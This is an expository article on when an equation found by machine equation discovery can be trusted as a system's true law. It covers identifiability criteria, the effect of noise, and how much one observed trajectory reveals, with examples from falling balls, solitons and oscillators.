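# When a Machine-Discovered Law Can Be Taken as the True Mechanism

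## What it means to say that a machine has found the true law

Equation discovery is the automated search for formulas that describe measured data. Given a table of measurements, such as the positions of a pendulum or the concentrations of chemicals in a cell over time, a program returns an equation that relates the quantities or describes how they change. Scientists call such an equation a governing equation, or a law. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this work to BACON, a program of the 1980s that recovered the form of well-known scientific laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences among columns of numbers. Programs have since become far better at producing equations that fit the data. But an equation that fits may not describe how the system works, because several different equations can fit the same measurements equally well.

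### The systems that propose laws

Symbolic regression is an automated search for a readable formula that fits data, without being given the formula's form. Ordinary regression finds the numbers a and b in y = ax + b, while symbolic regression must also find whether the relation is a line, a sine or a ratio. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so a program cannot try them all. The method in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) starts from random combinations of operators, functions, constants and measured variables, then recombines and alters them and keeps those that fit better. From motion-tracking data on a real double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), it produced the formula for the system's energy. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) added tests for simplifying properties such as symmetry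 and matching physical units. Its program recovered all 100 equations in a set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while earlier public software recovered 71.

Sparse regression narrows the search by assuming that only a few terms govern the system, which reduces the computation needed. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015; journal version 2016) introduced the best-known version, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). The researcher writes down a library of candidate terms, such as 1, x, y, x², xy and sin x. The program computes every term at every recorded moment and looks for a weighted sum that matches the measured rates of change. It fits all the weights by least squares, sets the small ones to zero, fits the remaining ones again, and repeats until the list of surviving terms stops changing. A term missing from the library can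 never appear in the answer.

An AI scientist is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, runs or requests experiments and reports conclusions with little human direction. Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose and ran experiments to distinguish among them, and revised the probability of each. Newer systems such as Robin use language models to search the literature, propose experiments and interpret the results. King would not call many of these systems AI scientists. In his view, an AI scientist must complete the whole loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised belief, and a language model that writes a research paper has not necessarily done so. Such systems often report a verbal explanation instead of an equation, but the problem of rival accounts that fit the same evidence is no smaller.

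### A falling ball with two laws

When a ball falls from rest without air resistance, its speed after time t is v = gt and the distance it has fallen is s = gt²/2, where g is about 9.8 m/s². Measurements of v and s fit both dv/dt = g and dv/dt = v²/(2s), because v²/(2s) = g²t²/(gt²) = g at every moment after release. More precise measurements or more drops from rest therefore cannot distinguish the two laws.

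If we now throw the ball downward at 10 m/s, its speed after 5 m satisfies v² = 10² + 2 × 9.8 × 5 = 198. The constant law gives an acceleration of 9.8 m/s² at that point, and the rival gives 198/10, or about 19.8 m/s², so one measurement there can distinguish them. The gap between the two predictions is v₀²/(2s), where v₀ is the speed of the throw and s is the distance fallen. It shrinks from 10 m/s² after 5 m to 0.1 m/s² after 500 m, so a measurement taken too late could miss the difference.

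Four terms follow from this example.

The compatible set consists of all laws or mechanisms that fit the same data and assumptions equally well. For the ball dropped from rest, it contains many more than two laws, because any weighted average of g and v²/(2s) belongs to it.

The function class is the set of equations allowed as answers. If the acceleration must be a linear formula, a + bv + cs, then only one law fits the drop. Since v = gt and s = gt²/2, the formula becomes a + bgt + cgt²/2, which equals g throughout the drop only if a = g and b and c are zero. If v² is also allowed, dv/dt = g + k(v² − 2gs) fits for every value of k, because the bracket is zero throughout the drop.

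A law is identifiable if a given kind of data determines it uniquely within a function class, the set of formulas assumed to be possible. The constant law is therefore identifiable from one drop if only linear formulas are allowed, but not if v² terms are also allowed, even though the ball and the data are the same. Calling an equation identifiable makes sense only if the data and the function class are named.

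A discriminating experiment is one for which the surviving candidates predict different outcomes, such as throwing the ball rather than dropping it again.

The problem in the simplified ball example also occurs with real equations. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (2022) gives an example of a single observed wave that satisfies both the Korteweg–De Vries equation, a standard model of shallow-water waves, and a much simpler one-way wave equation. Mathematicians have criteria for when data fit only one equation, which the next section explains.

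Researchers also narrow the possible answers by choosing which data to supply, an influence that is easy to overlook. Given only a pendulum's positions, Schmidt and Lipson's program returned the equation of a circle, the path the pendulum follows. Given velocities too, it returned energy laws, and with accelerations added, it returned the equation of motion. For the double pendulum, data from fast, chaotic swings alone led the program to conservation of angular momentum, which holds only approximately, when the swings are fast enough for gravity to have little effect. The program found the exact energy laws once the researchers added data from slow swings.

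Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program needed no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) dispute that in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They prove that the published scoring formula for larger systems gives every candidate the same score, and argue that a version able to produce the reported results would have built into it a consequence of Hamilton's equations or of Newton's second law, both standard statements of classical mechanics. Their account of what the program computed is a reconstruction, so it does not settle the dispute. But the pendulum results show that what the program found depended a good deal on the choice of measurements.

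### Four claims, from weak to strong

"The machine found the law" can mean any of four things:

1. The law predicts further data of the same kind as the data that produced it.
2. The law predicts what happens under new conditions.
3. The law is the equation that generated the data.
4. The law names the parts and interactions that determine how the system responds when someone intervenes in it.

Most reported successes show that an equation predicts data similar to the data it was fitted to, usually by testing it on measurements held back from the fitting. This is weak evidence for anything more. In *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) simulated a three-variable model of the atmosphere and gave SINDy a library that excluded every term in the true equations. The resulting equations therefore contained no correct terms, but on two of five trajectories in which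 the system repeats a small cycle, they still reached an R² of 1.00 on held-out data, where 1 means perfect prediction.

Prediction under new conditions is a harder test, and *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, treats it as the right one because an algorithm that only has to predict within its training range is doing ordinary regression. Brunton and colleagues make a similar point with Kepler and Newton. Kepler's ellipses described the orbits that astronomers had observed, but not how a planet would move if something disturbed it. Newton's dynamics covered both, and engineers could use them to land a spacecraft on the Moon.

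The result depends, though, on which new conditions the researcher picks. If the ball is dropped from rest on the Moon, the formula v²/(2s) still gives the right acceleration without adjustment, while the constant law needs a new value of g, about 1.6 m/s². A researcher who compared only drops from rest on several planets would therefore have good reason to prefer v²/(2s), even though it is the wrong law.

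Saying that a law is the generating equation means that its rivals are false, including those that agree with it on everything measured so far. Gallo and colleagues give a physical example. Gravity's pull on a planet weakens with the square of its distance r from the star, while a linear spring pulls harder as r grows. On a perfectly circular orbit r never changes, so a spring of the right stiffness produces exactly the same motion as gravity. If r varies by up to 1% around the circle, the two forces differ by at most about 3%, which modest noise can hide. In a simulation, the researcher wrote the generating equation and can compare the discovered law with it, but in a laboratory nobody has that equation, so the only way to identify the true law is to eliminate its rivals.

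Even a correct equation can fail to identify the cause. If the ball falls inside a closed cabin on the Earth, its motion follows dv/dt = g. Measured from the floor, its motion follows the same law if the cabin is in a rocket far from any planet, with an engine accelerating it at 9.8 m/s². If the engine is switched off, the ball in the rocket stops accelerating towards the floor. This change can't be predicted from the equation, which doesn't include the engine. Philosophers call the general problem underdetermination, and a later section discusses it.

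The ranking has exceptions. A biologist who knows which enzyme acts on which molecule can predict the effect of removing the enzyme without knowing the exact rate equation. The ranking is still a good guide to how much evidence a claim needs.

### Law and mechanism

A law is an equation that states how measured quantities depend on one another or change over time. A mechanism is the parts and interactions that produce the data and determine how the system responds when something in it changes. Recent writers on scientific machine learning mostly accept a distinction like this, but they draw the line in different places.

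In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) define a mechanism as a set of entities and the activity through which they evolve. They treat a scientific law as a mechanism of exceptionally broad scope, which makes finding a law of physics the same kind of task as finding a biochemical pathway. *SysBio-SR* (2026), a benchmark for symbolic regression in systems biology, defines a mechanism more concretely as the reaction network (which substances turn into which) and the rate law of each reaction. Different networks can produce the same concentration curves, so a program may reproduce every curve and still have the wrong network.

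McCormick (2026), in *Position*, defines a mechanism as whatever stable structure explains how a system responds to interventions. This can be a causal pathway, a conservation law, or just the fact that one variable raises another. McCormick focuses on particular questions about a mechanism rather than the whole mechanism, and counts a question as identified when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. For example, one drop from rest doesn't establish which law governs the ball, but both candidate laws predict the same motion for the next drop from rest, so that question has an answer. How a thrown ball will accelerate remains open. A practical decision often needs only one such answer, so it can be made without singling out one mechanism.

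McCormick cites the miasma theory, which held that bad air causes disease, as a historical warning. The theory was wrong about the cause, even though foul surroundings did predict outbreaks and sanitation often improved health. Sanitation changed both the smell and the microbes, so evidence that microbes were responsible had to come from observations that separated the two.

In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) argue that understanding the mechanism matters more than having a short formula. They consider it a mistake to assume that a short formula is an understandable one, as the literature on equation discovery often has. They imagine a program that relates the bending u of a beam to the applied force F by u = λ₁F − λ₂F², where λ₁ and λ₂ are fitted constants. An engineer reads the first term as ordinary elasticity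 and the second as the beam stiffening, but only because engineers already know how beams behave. If F were hours of study and u a test result, the same formula would explain very little. Kepler's laws were also short, but Kepler did not know why they held. Newton explained them about 70 years later by deriving them from mechanics and an inverse-square law of gravity.

Rowan and Doostan therefore call a learned model interpretable only if it can be derived from basic physical principles, or if it fills in an empirical part of a model that was derived from them. They accept that a newly discovered basic principle is never interpretable under this definition, since there is nothing more basic to derive it from. That makes the definition a poor test for the discoveries people most hope machines will make. McCormick's criterion, response to intervention, is a better test for these discoveries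 because a laboratory can often check it before any theory exists. A derivation from known principles is then strong additional support. Rowan and Doostan grant that short formulas still have a more modest value, because they are easier for someone to derive later, as Kepler's were.

Anyone judging a machine-discovered law can start by asking whether the data could determine a single equation, and how much one observed trajectory can contribute. The next step is to consider the problems that a good fit alone cannot resolve: hidden variables, parameters the measurements never determine, equations shared by several mechanisms, and noise. Benchmark scores and tests on hidden laws then indicate roughly how often a method recovers the right answer when that answer is known. The last steps are to choose experiments for which the remaining candidates predict different results, and to apply the same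 checks to AI scientists' explanations.

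## Check whether the data fit only one equation

Many laws fit the ball dropped from rest because v² − 2gs is zero throughout the fall. Whenever more than one law fits noise-free data, some expression is zero throughout the data, and adding it to one law produces another. A researcher can search the data for such expressions without knowing the true equation.

### The criterion and its proof

In *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, Scholl and colleagues turn this observation into a criterion. Suppose instruments record a quantity u, such as the height of water in a channel, at many times t and positions x. The rate at which u changes in time is uₜ, and its first, second and third derivatives along the channel are uₓ, uₓₓ and uₓₓₓ. The researcher chooses a function class and a set of features, the quantities that may appear in the equation. If the features are u and uₓ, the task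 is to find a function F in the class such that uₜ = F(u, uₓ) at every recorded point.

If such an F exists, it is the only one in its class exactly when no function in the class except the zero function equals zero at all the observed feature values.

If such an H exists, then F + H is a different function that fits as well as F does, because H is zero at every recorded point. Conversely, if two different functions F and G both fit, then F − G is such an H, because it is zero at every recorded point but is not the zero function.

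The argument works only if sums and differences of functions in the class are also in the class. Linear, polynomial, analytic and continuous functions all meet this condition. Formulas of limited length do not, since the sum of two five-term formulas can have ten terms, and most discovery programs limit length. If only one equation in the wider class fits the data, no other formula within the length limit can fit them. But if a second equation in the wider class also fits, it may exceed the limit, so the data may still fit only one short formula.

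### What each function class requires

| Equations allowed | Exactly one fits if | Strength of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | no weighted sum of the features is zero throughout the data | necessary and sufficient |
| Polynomial or algebraic | no polynomial in the features is zero throughout the data | necessary and sufficient |
| Analytic | the Jacobian of the features has full rank at one point or more | sufficient only |
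| Continuous or smooth | the observed feature values come arbitrarily close to every combination of values | necessary and sufficient |

**Linear equations.** The features must be linearly independent. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (Pan and Bölcskei, 2026) gives an example that amounts to two quantities x and y with dx/dt = x and dy/dt = x + y. If the system starts at x = 0, x stays at zero and y grows the same way whether the second equation is dy/dt = x + y or dy/dt = 5x + y, so the recording contains no information about how x affects y. Any other starting value of x distinguishes the two equations. SINDy also belongs in this row of the table, because its answer is always a weighted sum of library terms. Those terms, including any powers and products, are the features.

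Preferring equations with few terms does not remove the difficulty. *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) summarises *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) as finding that linear systems with realistic numbers of missing terms have a positive probability of being unidentifiable, unlike systems in which every term is present.

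For waves and diffusion, whether the data fit only one equation depends on how many wavelengths they contain. The function u = e⁻ᵗ sin x satisfies the diffusion equation uₜ = uₓₓ, but it also satisfies uₜ = −u, which describes decay in place, because uₓₓ = −u for this one wave. If the data also contain a wave of half the length, the two equations differ, because diffusion makes the shorter wave decay four times as fast, while decay in place reduces both at the same rate. *How much can one learn a partial differential equation from its solution?* (He, Zhao and Zhong, 2022) proves that two closely spaced snapshots determine a linear equation with constant coefficients if the solution contains enough different waves. Equations with higher derivatives need more waves. Diffusion damps short waves fastest, so the timing of the data also matters. In the paper's simulations, the second half of a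 diffusion recording was much less varied than the first, while a recording of a wave carried along at constant speed lost no variety.

**Polynomial equations.** For the data to fit only one polynomial equation, the features must be algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial relation connects them. For example, u = sin(x + t) has uₓ = cos(x + t). No weighted sum of sine and cosine is zero everywhere unless both weights are zero, so uₜ = uₓ is the only linear equation in these features that fits. But u² + uₓ² = 1, so uₜ = uₓ + u² + uₓ² − 1 fits equally well. The same condition applies to algebraic functions, which include ratios and roots.

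**Analytic equations.** An analytic function is one that a power series describes near each point, such as a polynomial, exponential or sine. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each feature changes with time and with each position coordinate. If it has full rank at some point, the features vary independently there, and their observed values fill a small solid region. An analytic function that is zero throughout such a region is zero everywhere, so no H exists. Data can fail this full-rank test and still fit only one analytic equation. The test also needs at least as many variables as features, so a recording over time and one dimension of space, which has two variables, allows at most two features.

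**Continuous equations.** If the observed values leave any gap, we can add to F a continuous function that is positive inside the gap and zero outside it, and the result will still fit the data. Suppose a researcher stretches a spring by up to 10 cm and finds that force is proportional to stretch. A continuous law could match every reading and take any continuous form beyond 10 cm. An analytic law that is proportional up to 10 cm must stay proportional at every length, but real springs do not. The prediction beyond 10 cm comes entirely from the choice of class of equations.

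Enlarging the class adds possible functions H and never removes any, so the data must cover more varied combinations of feature values to exclude them all. Adding features also requires more varied data. For u = (x + 2t)eᵗ, the equation uₜ = u + 2uₓ is the only analytic equation in u and uₓ that fits. But uₓₓ is zero for this u, so once uₓₓ is added to the features, uₜ = u + 2uₓ + uₓₓ fits too. A researcher who adds library terms as a precaution may lose the uniqueness that the smaller library had.

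### One soliton, two equations

A soliton is a single hump that travels without changing shape. The Korteweg–De Vries (KdV) equation for shallow water, uₜ = −6uuₓ − uₓₓₓ, has the soliton solution

u = (c/2) sech²(½√c (x − ct − a)),

where sech² is a bell-shaped curve, a is the starting position and c is the speed. The height is c/2, so taller solitons travel faster. But anything that moves at speed c without changing shape also satisfies the one-way wave equation uₜ = −c uₓ, in which height has no effect on speed.

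Subtracting one right-hand side from the other gives the function that vanishes:

H = c uₓ − 6uuₓ − uₓₓₓ.

A single soliton satisfies both the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation and the one-way wave equation, so data from it cannot show which is the true law. Rudy, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations*, extended sparse regression to equations of this kind and tried it on a single soliton. The program prefers simpler equations, so it wrongly returned the one-way wave equation, which has one term besides the time derivative where KdV has two.

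If we add a recording of a second soliton with a different speed c′, −6uuₓ − uₓₓₓ equals −c′uₓ for that wave, so H becomes (c − c′)uₓ, which is nonzero wherever the wave slopes. No single constant c fits both waves, while KdV fits both without adjustment. Given two solitons, Rudy and colleagues' program returned KdV. *Discover governing differential equations from evolving systems* (2023) reports that solitons of speed 5 and speed 1, when analyzed separately, each gave a one-way wave equation, with different coefficients. A supposed constant that changes between recordings is a good sign that the equation lacks a term.

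Rudy and colleagues write that two amplitudes determine the equation uniquely. That is true for some libraries only. If each term is a power of u multiplied by at most one derivative, up to the third, then two speeds do exclude every rival. If the library also contains products of derivatives, consider

H = uuₓₓ − uₓ² + u³.

Substituting the soliton formula into this expression gives zero for every speed c. Adding any multiple of the expression to the KdV equation therefore gives an equation that still fits a thousand solitons recorded one at a time. A recording of two solitons colliding would rule out the added term, because the combined wave does not have the shape of a single soliton.

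Scholl and colleagues object that Rudy and colleagues could resolve the ambiguity only because they knew which equation they wanted. The objection is fair, since a researcher who had seen one soliton and found a simple equation that fit perfectly would have had no reason to look for another equation. Calculating H gives the researcher a reason to look, and it shows that the next measurements should come from conditions under which H is not zero.

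### Run the check

1. Choose the features and the function class, and write out the candidate terms. For polynomials up to degree 2 in u and uₓ, these are u, uₓ, u², uuₓ and uₓ², plus a constant if the equation may contain one.
2. Build the feature matrix, with one row for each recorded point and one column for each term.
3. Compute the singular values of the matrix. The smallest one measures how close some weighted sum of the columns comes to zero, when the squares of the weights add up to 1. If it is zero, those weights are the coefficients of H.
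4. Recompute the derivatives with more accurate formulas and see whether the smallest singular value falls towards zero.
5. If there are no more features than variables, compute the rank of the Jacobian at many points as well.

The repetition in step 4 matters because derivatives computed from data are never exact. Scholl and colleagues sampled u = exp(x − 3t) at 60,000 points. For this function uₓ = u, so the two columns of the matrix should be identical and the smallest singular value should be zero. With a basic derivative formula the value was 10, which makes the columns look clearly independent. As the formulas became more accurate, the value fell exponentially, which revealed that more than one equation fit the data. The value did not fall this way for data that fit only one linear equation.

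The Jacobian test behaves similarly. For u = 1/(t + x), which satisfies both uₜ = uₓ and uₜ = −u², the smallest singular values of the Jacobian dropped from about 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻¹² as the derivatives improved. A Jacobian that lacks full rank everywhere proves that several polynomial equations fit only if u is itself an algebraic function, as it is here. Otherwise the researcher has to return to the feature matrix and try more terms. Full rank at one point is enough to show that a single analytic equation fits. (The paper's list of steps has a slip here and gives the opposite verdict, but its theorem is correct.)

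For data from a single soliton, whether the equation was unique depended on the class of equations considered. With the linear terms u, uₓ, uₓₓ and uₓₓₓ, the smallest singular value of the feature matrix did not fall, so only one linear equation fits. Adding all products of two terms made it fall exponentially, so more than one equation in that larger class fits.

Gallo and colleagues recommend an equivalent calculation, which is to average the products of every pair of library terms over the data and compute the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. This eigenvalue equals the smallest singular value squared, divided by the number of rows. If it is zero, more data of the same kind cannot help, because it would repeat the same combinations of feature values. If it is small but positive, more or cleaner data can help, and a later section covers how much. The eigenvalue distinguished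 easy from hard cases in their simulations, but they have not tested whether it predicts recovery by itself.

*From Video-to-PDE* (2026) uses the same idea on video of a spreading plume of dye. The researchers did not know the equation in advance, so they compared a series of nested libraries, from drift and diffusion alone up to a library with several nonlinear terms. For each library, they computed the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which becomes very large when some columns nearly duplicate others. Comparing nested libraries is generally good practice because it shows which added term makes the data fit more than one equation.

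### When the data are noisy

Noise keeps the columns from cancelling completely, so an exact zero is impossible. Differentiation makes this worse, because each order of differentiation divides the error by roughly the spacing between measurements. With readings accurate to 0.001 and spaced 0.1 apart, the error is about 0.01 in the first derivative and about 1 in the third, which appears in the KdV equation. Closer spacing increases this error.

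Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024), in *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, adapt both tests to noise. They divide the smallest singular value by the largest, so that the overall scale of the data does not matter. A standard theorem states that errors in a matrix can shift each singular value by no more than the total size of the errors. From this they derive two limits:

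- If several equations fit, the ratio cannot be higher than a ceiling that depends on the noise. A ratio above the ceiling therefore shows that only one equation fits.
- If only one equation fits, the ratio cannot be lower than a floor, which also depends on the noise. A ratio below the floor shows that several fit.

A ratio between the floor and the ceiling is compatible with either answer, so the method is inconclusive. This happens more often as noise increases, because the ceiling rises and the floor drops. Hauger and colleagues attribute these inconclusive results to the problem rather than the method, since at some level of noise the data do not contain the answer.

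They tested the method on simulated data with u and uₓ as the only features, and with noise measured relative to the size of the signal. For linear equations, it recognised unique cases correctly until the noise level reached 10⁻¹. It recognised ambiguous cases only up to about 10⁻⁵, and only with accurate derivative formulas. The Jacobian test needs further derivatives and was much more sensitive to noise. It classified all the unique cases correctly up to 10⁻⁶ and the ambiguous ones up to 10⁻⁹.

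Unique and ambiguous cases differ because a tiny error is enough to lift a singular value off zero but hardly changes a value well above zero. Most laboratory data have noise far above 10⁻⁵. With such data, the linear test can sometimes confirm that only one equation fits, but it will seldom detect that several do, which is what the researcher most needs to know. An inconclusive result should therefore count as a warning that more than one equation may fit.

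The limits also depend on unknown quantities, such as the singular values of the noise-free matrix. Hauger and colleagues estimated these from the noisy data, assuming, for example, that the true largest singular value was between 0.5 and 1.5 times the observed one. The theorems guarantee the verdict only if such assumptions are correct.

### What a pass does not certify

Most importantly, an equation can pass the check even when the true equation is outside the chosen class. For example, the one-way wave equation is the only linear equation that fits the single soliton, and it fits perfectly, but the nonlinear KdV equation produced the wave, and we can't detect the mistake from the recording.

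A class of candidate equations that is too small sometimes fits the data poorly, which at least makes the failure visible. Morina and colleagues simulated the Brusselator, a model of reacting and diffusing chemicals that contains the term u²v. Polynomials of degree 2 cannot express this term, and their errors stayed high however complete the data were. Degree 3 worked best. A larger class, with sines and division, succeeded only when the measurements were nearly complete, and in fewer runs, probably because the program had many more formulas to search. According to the 2026 review *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems*, methods with a fixed library of terms may fail when the true law contains ratios or nested functions.

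The reason for believing that the true law belongs to a class must therefore come from somewhere else, such as established physics or earlier experiments. A report of a discovered law should name the largest class in which the law remained unique and say why the true law should belong to it.

Even when the data fit only one equation, the program may not find it. Morina and colleagues generated data from uₜ = u + 2uₓ, the only linear equation that fits those data. Their program returned 1.006u + 2.116uₓ − 0.005uₓ² − 0.535. The two main coefficients are close, but the true law has no constant term.

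A program may also give no warning when the data fail the check. For u = exp(x − t), every equation uₜ = a₁u + a₂uₓ with a₁ + a₂ = −1 fits exactly. The same program returned uₜ = −0.982u − 0.016uₓ, which looks like a slightly noisy measurement of the law uₜ = −u. To favour simple formulas, the program chooses among fitting equations by penalising the absolute sizes of the coefficients. But the penalty is the same for uₜ = −u, uₜ = −uₓ and every other fitting equation with two negative coefficients, so neither the data nor the penalty gave any reason to prefer the answer it returned.

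## Judge what one observed trajectory can reveal

Researchers can often only observe a system. Nobody can restart a planet from a different orbit, and a hospital may have a single recording of a patient's heartbeat. The system's motion then determines which states appear in the data, and therefore how many laws fit the data.

### One circle, three laws

The harmonic oscillator is an idealised spring without friction. In suitable units, its position x and velocity y follow

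x′ = y, y′ = −x,

where the prime means rate of change. The point (x, y) moves around a circle at constant speed. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When Is a System Discoverable from Data?*, point out that a law whose speed of rotation depends on the radius can produce the same circle. One such law multiplies both right-hand sides by x² + y²:

x′ = (x² + y²)y, y′ = −(x² + y²)x.

On the circle of radius 1 the extra factor equals 1, so the two laws produce identical motion. On a circle of radius r, the oscillator still takes 2π time units per turn, while motion under the other law takes 2π/r². At radius 2 the periods are 2π and π/2.

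A third law fits the unit circle too:

x′ = y + x(1 − x² − y²), y′ = −x + y(1 − x² − y²).

The added terms are zero at radius 1 and push the point back towards that radius from anywhere else. A system with this law recovers its old rhythm after a disturbance, roughly as a heartbeat does, whereas a frictionless spring keeps the new amplitude. These are different mechanisms, but both perfectly fit a recording of undisturbed motion.

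A second recording, at radius 2, would rule out both rivals but not every other possible rival. If we multiply the oscillator's law by 1 + (r² − 1)(r² − 4), the result fits both circles but gives a rotation 41 times as fast as the oscillator's at radius 3. The same construction works for any finite number of circles, although the rival becomes more contrived with each one. A researcher who has good reason to consider only linear laws needs just one circle, because x and y are not proportional along it.

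### Motion that covers enough of the space

Shumaylov and colleagues call a system discoverable within a function class if at least one of its trajectories fits only one equation in that class. This definition is generous, since the system's other trajectories may fit many equations. By the criterion in the previous section, a trajectory that fits only one equation must be varied enough that the zero function is the only function in the class that vanishes all along it.

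For continuous functions, the trajectory must therefore come arbitrarily close to every state in the region. A theorem George Birkhoff published in 1922 shows that such a trajectory exists exactly when the system is topologically transitive. A system is transitive if, for any two small patches of the region, some trajectory leads from the first into the second. Shumaylov and colleagues conclude that a system is discoverable among continuous functions exactly when it is transitive.

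Nearly all topological definitions of chaos include transitivity, so chaos throughout the region is enough. It is not necessary, because a point can circle a doughnut-shaped surface in both directions at steady rates whose ratio is irrational. The point eventually passes close to every point of the surface, but points that start close together stay close, so the motion is not chaotic. The paper's subtitle, "Discovery requires chaos", therefore goes further than this theorem.

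Few real systems visit every state. Friction makes most of them settle onto an attractor, a smaller set of states that the motion approaches and then stays near. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, has a chaotic attractor with zero volume. A continuous law could match the Lorenz equations on the attractor and differ from them arbitrarily elsewhere.

Analytic functions are more rigid. A nonzero analytic function of d variables can vanish only on a set of dimension at most d − 1, which in three variables is at most a surface. If the attractor's dimension is above d − 1, no such set can contain it, and only one analytic law fits a trajectory that passes close to all of it. Chaotic attractors can have fractional dimensions because they consist of infinitely many thin layers. The Lorenz attractor's dimension is about 2.06, just above the required 2. The proof that it exceeds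 2 relies on two earlier results, a bound on the dimension for an idealised version of the Lorenz flow and a proof that the actual equations behave like that version. The Rössler system, another chaotic model, has an estimated rather than proven dimension of 2.01.

A non-chaotic system can also be discoverable among analytic functions, as Shumaylov and colleagues show by adding friction to the oscillator:

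x′ = −y − εx, y′ = x − εy, with ε above zero.

Each trajectory now spirals into the centre and crosses every line through the centre infinitely often. If an analytic function is zero at all the crossings on one of these lines, its zeros accumulate at the centre, so it must be zero along the whole line. Since this holds for every line, the function is zero everywhere and no rival exists. This spiral is a counterexample to the claim, in Morina and colleagues' summary of the paper, that equations are in general discoverable only from chaotic systems.

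The argument holds only for perfect data, though. With ε = 0.1, each turn reduces the amplitude to 53% of its previous value, and after ten turns less than 0.2% remains, so nearly all the crossings occur where an instrument would record only noise. An analytic function is determined by its values on any short interval, so a perfect one-second recording would be as informative as an endless one. No laboratory can make a perfect recording, so a uniqueness theorem for analytic functions shows what is possible in principle but not how much real data a researcher needs.

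The third law for the unit circle shows that the useful data may lie at the start of a trajectory. If the system starts at radius 2, it spirals inwards, and the same argument about crossings leaves only one analytic law. But after one turn the radius differs from 1 by about a millionth, and from then on the oscillator fits just as well at any realistic precision. Researchers often discard the start of a recording as "burn-in" to study the settled motion, but here that would remove all the data that distinguish the laws. Gallo and colleagues add that the early part helps only if it contains combinations of states that the settled motion lacks.

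### Why a conserved quantity leaves the law open

A conserved quantity, such as energy, stays constant along each trajectory. Suppose G is conserved and equals c on the recorded trajectory. Then G − c is zero throughout the data but not everywhere, and adding any multiple of it to the law gives another law that fits. Shumaylov and colleagues conclude that an analytic system with a nonconstant analytic conserved quantity is never discoverable among analytic functions. The oscillator conserves x² + y², which made its rival laws easy to construct.

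If energy is conserved, one trajectory can't show how a system behaves at other energies, even if the motion looks chaotic. An ideal double pendulum swings wildly, but it only visits states with its starting energy. A law that is correct at that energy but makes everything happen twice as fast at twice the energy would therefore match a recording of the pendulum exactly.

How much this matters depends on the library of candidate terms. For the oscillator on its unit circle, a library with only x and y gives a unique answer, but if the library also has a constant and all terms of degree 2, x′ = y + k(x² + y² − 1) fits for every k. A pendulum with angle x and angular velocity y follows x′ = y and y′ = −sin x in suitable units, and its energy is y²/2 − cos x. A library with y, sin x, cos x, y² and a constant therefore contains both the true law and a family of other laws that fit the same trajectory.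 A researcher who knows of a conserved quantity should check whether the library can express it before running a discovery program.

The same knowledge can sometimes remove the ambiguity, but knowing only that energy is conserved is not enough. The oscillator's faster rival also conserves x² + y², so this fact excludes neither law. The extra knowledge has to determine the speed. Shumaylov and colleagues give a relation that does so by requiring that the point always move at right angles to the line from the centre, at a speed equal to its distance from the centre. Only two velocities are then possible at each state, clockwise and anticlockwise, and one trajectory shows which is right.

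They also prove a version that keeps the first statement but replaces the second with a symmetry condition. The table of rates at which x′ and y′ change with x and y must be skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. One trajectory away from the centre then determines the oscillator. But in two variables this condition allows only laws of the form x′ = a + ωy, y′ = b − ωx, a steady rotation plus a constant drift. The assumption therefore supplies most of the law, leaving only the three numbers a, b and ω to find. A researcher who relies on a symmetry in this way needs evidence for it from outside the recording.

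### Does chaos also amplify the errors?

Chaos makes measurements of a system more informative, but it also magnifies small differences in the system's state. In the most chaotic version of the atmosphere model that Gallo and colleagues simulated, a small error in the starting state grows tenfold about every 11 time units, which ruins long forecasts. An error in reading an instrument does not grow, because it has no effect on the system. SINDy compares each recorded state with the rate of change at the same moment, so a bad reading affects only the comparisons near it. Methods that simulate a candidate law across the whole recording are more sensitive to such errors.

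The uniqueness theorems can't settle the question, since they assume perfect data. An early version of the paper by Shumaylov and colleagues named stability under noise as the most significant unsolved problem. A later version proves a partial result for finite libraries. It assumes that the system forgets its starting state exponentially fast, that its motion covers enough states to determine the law, and that the noise is below some threshold. For a long enough recording of duration T, the error of a least-squares fit is then, with high probability, at most of the order of

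δᵥ + δ + 1/√T,

where δ bounds the error in the states and δᵥ the error in their rates of change. Recording for four times as long halves the last term and leaves the other two as they were. As the previous section explained, errors in rates of change are usually the larger problem. The bound also covers only the average error over states that the system visits, so the fitted law could still be badly wrong elsewhere.

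Simulations give a more direct answer. Gallo and colleagues kept the equations of their atmosphere model fixed and varied one number, the strength of the forcing, so that the model came to rest, repeated a cycle or became chaotic. They tried SINDy, with polynomial terms up to degree 3, and PySR, a symbolic regression program that evolves formulas. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards correct terms with accurate coefficients. Without noise, the results were:

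| Motion | SINDy | PySR | Given only the true terms | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0.25 or less | 0.25 or less | SINDy 0, PySR 0.49 | 0 |
| Small cycle | levels off at 0.64 | levels off at 0.89 | 1.0 for both | 0.00006 |
| Large cycle and five chaotic settings | 0.99 or more | 0.99 or more | 0.98 or more | 0.0016 to 0.005 |

The last column is the eigenvalue check from the previous section, where zero means that several laws in the library fit equally well. The large cycle did as well as chaos, so chaos is unnecessary when the library is this small. A system at rest shows only one state, which is not enough to determine the law even when the correct terms are known.

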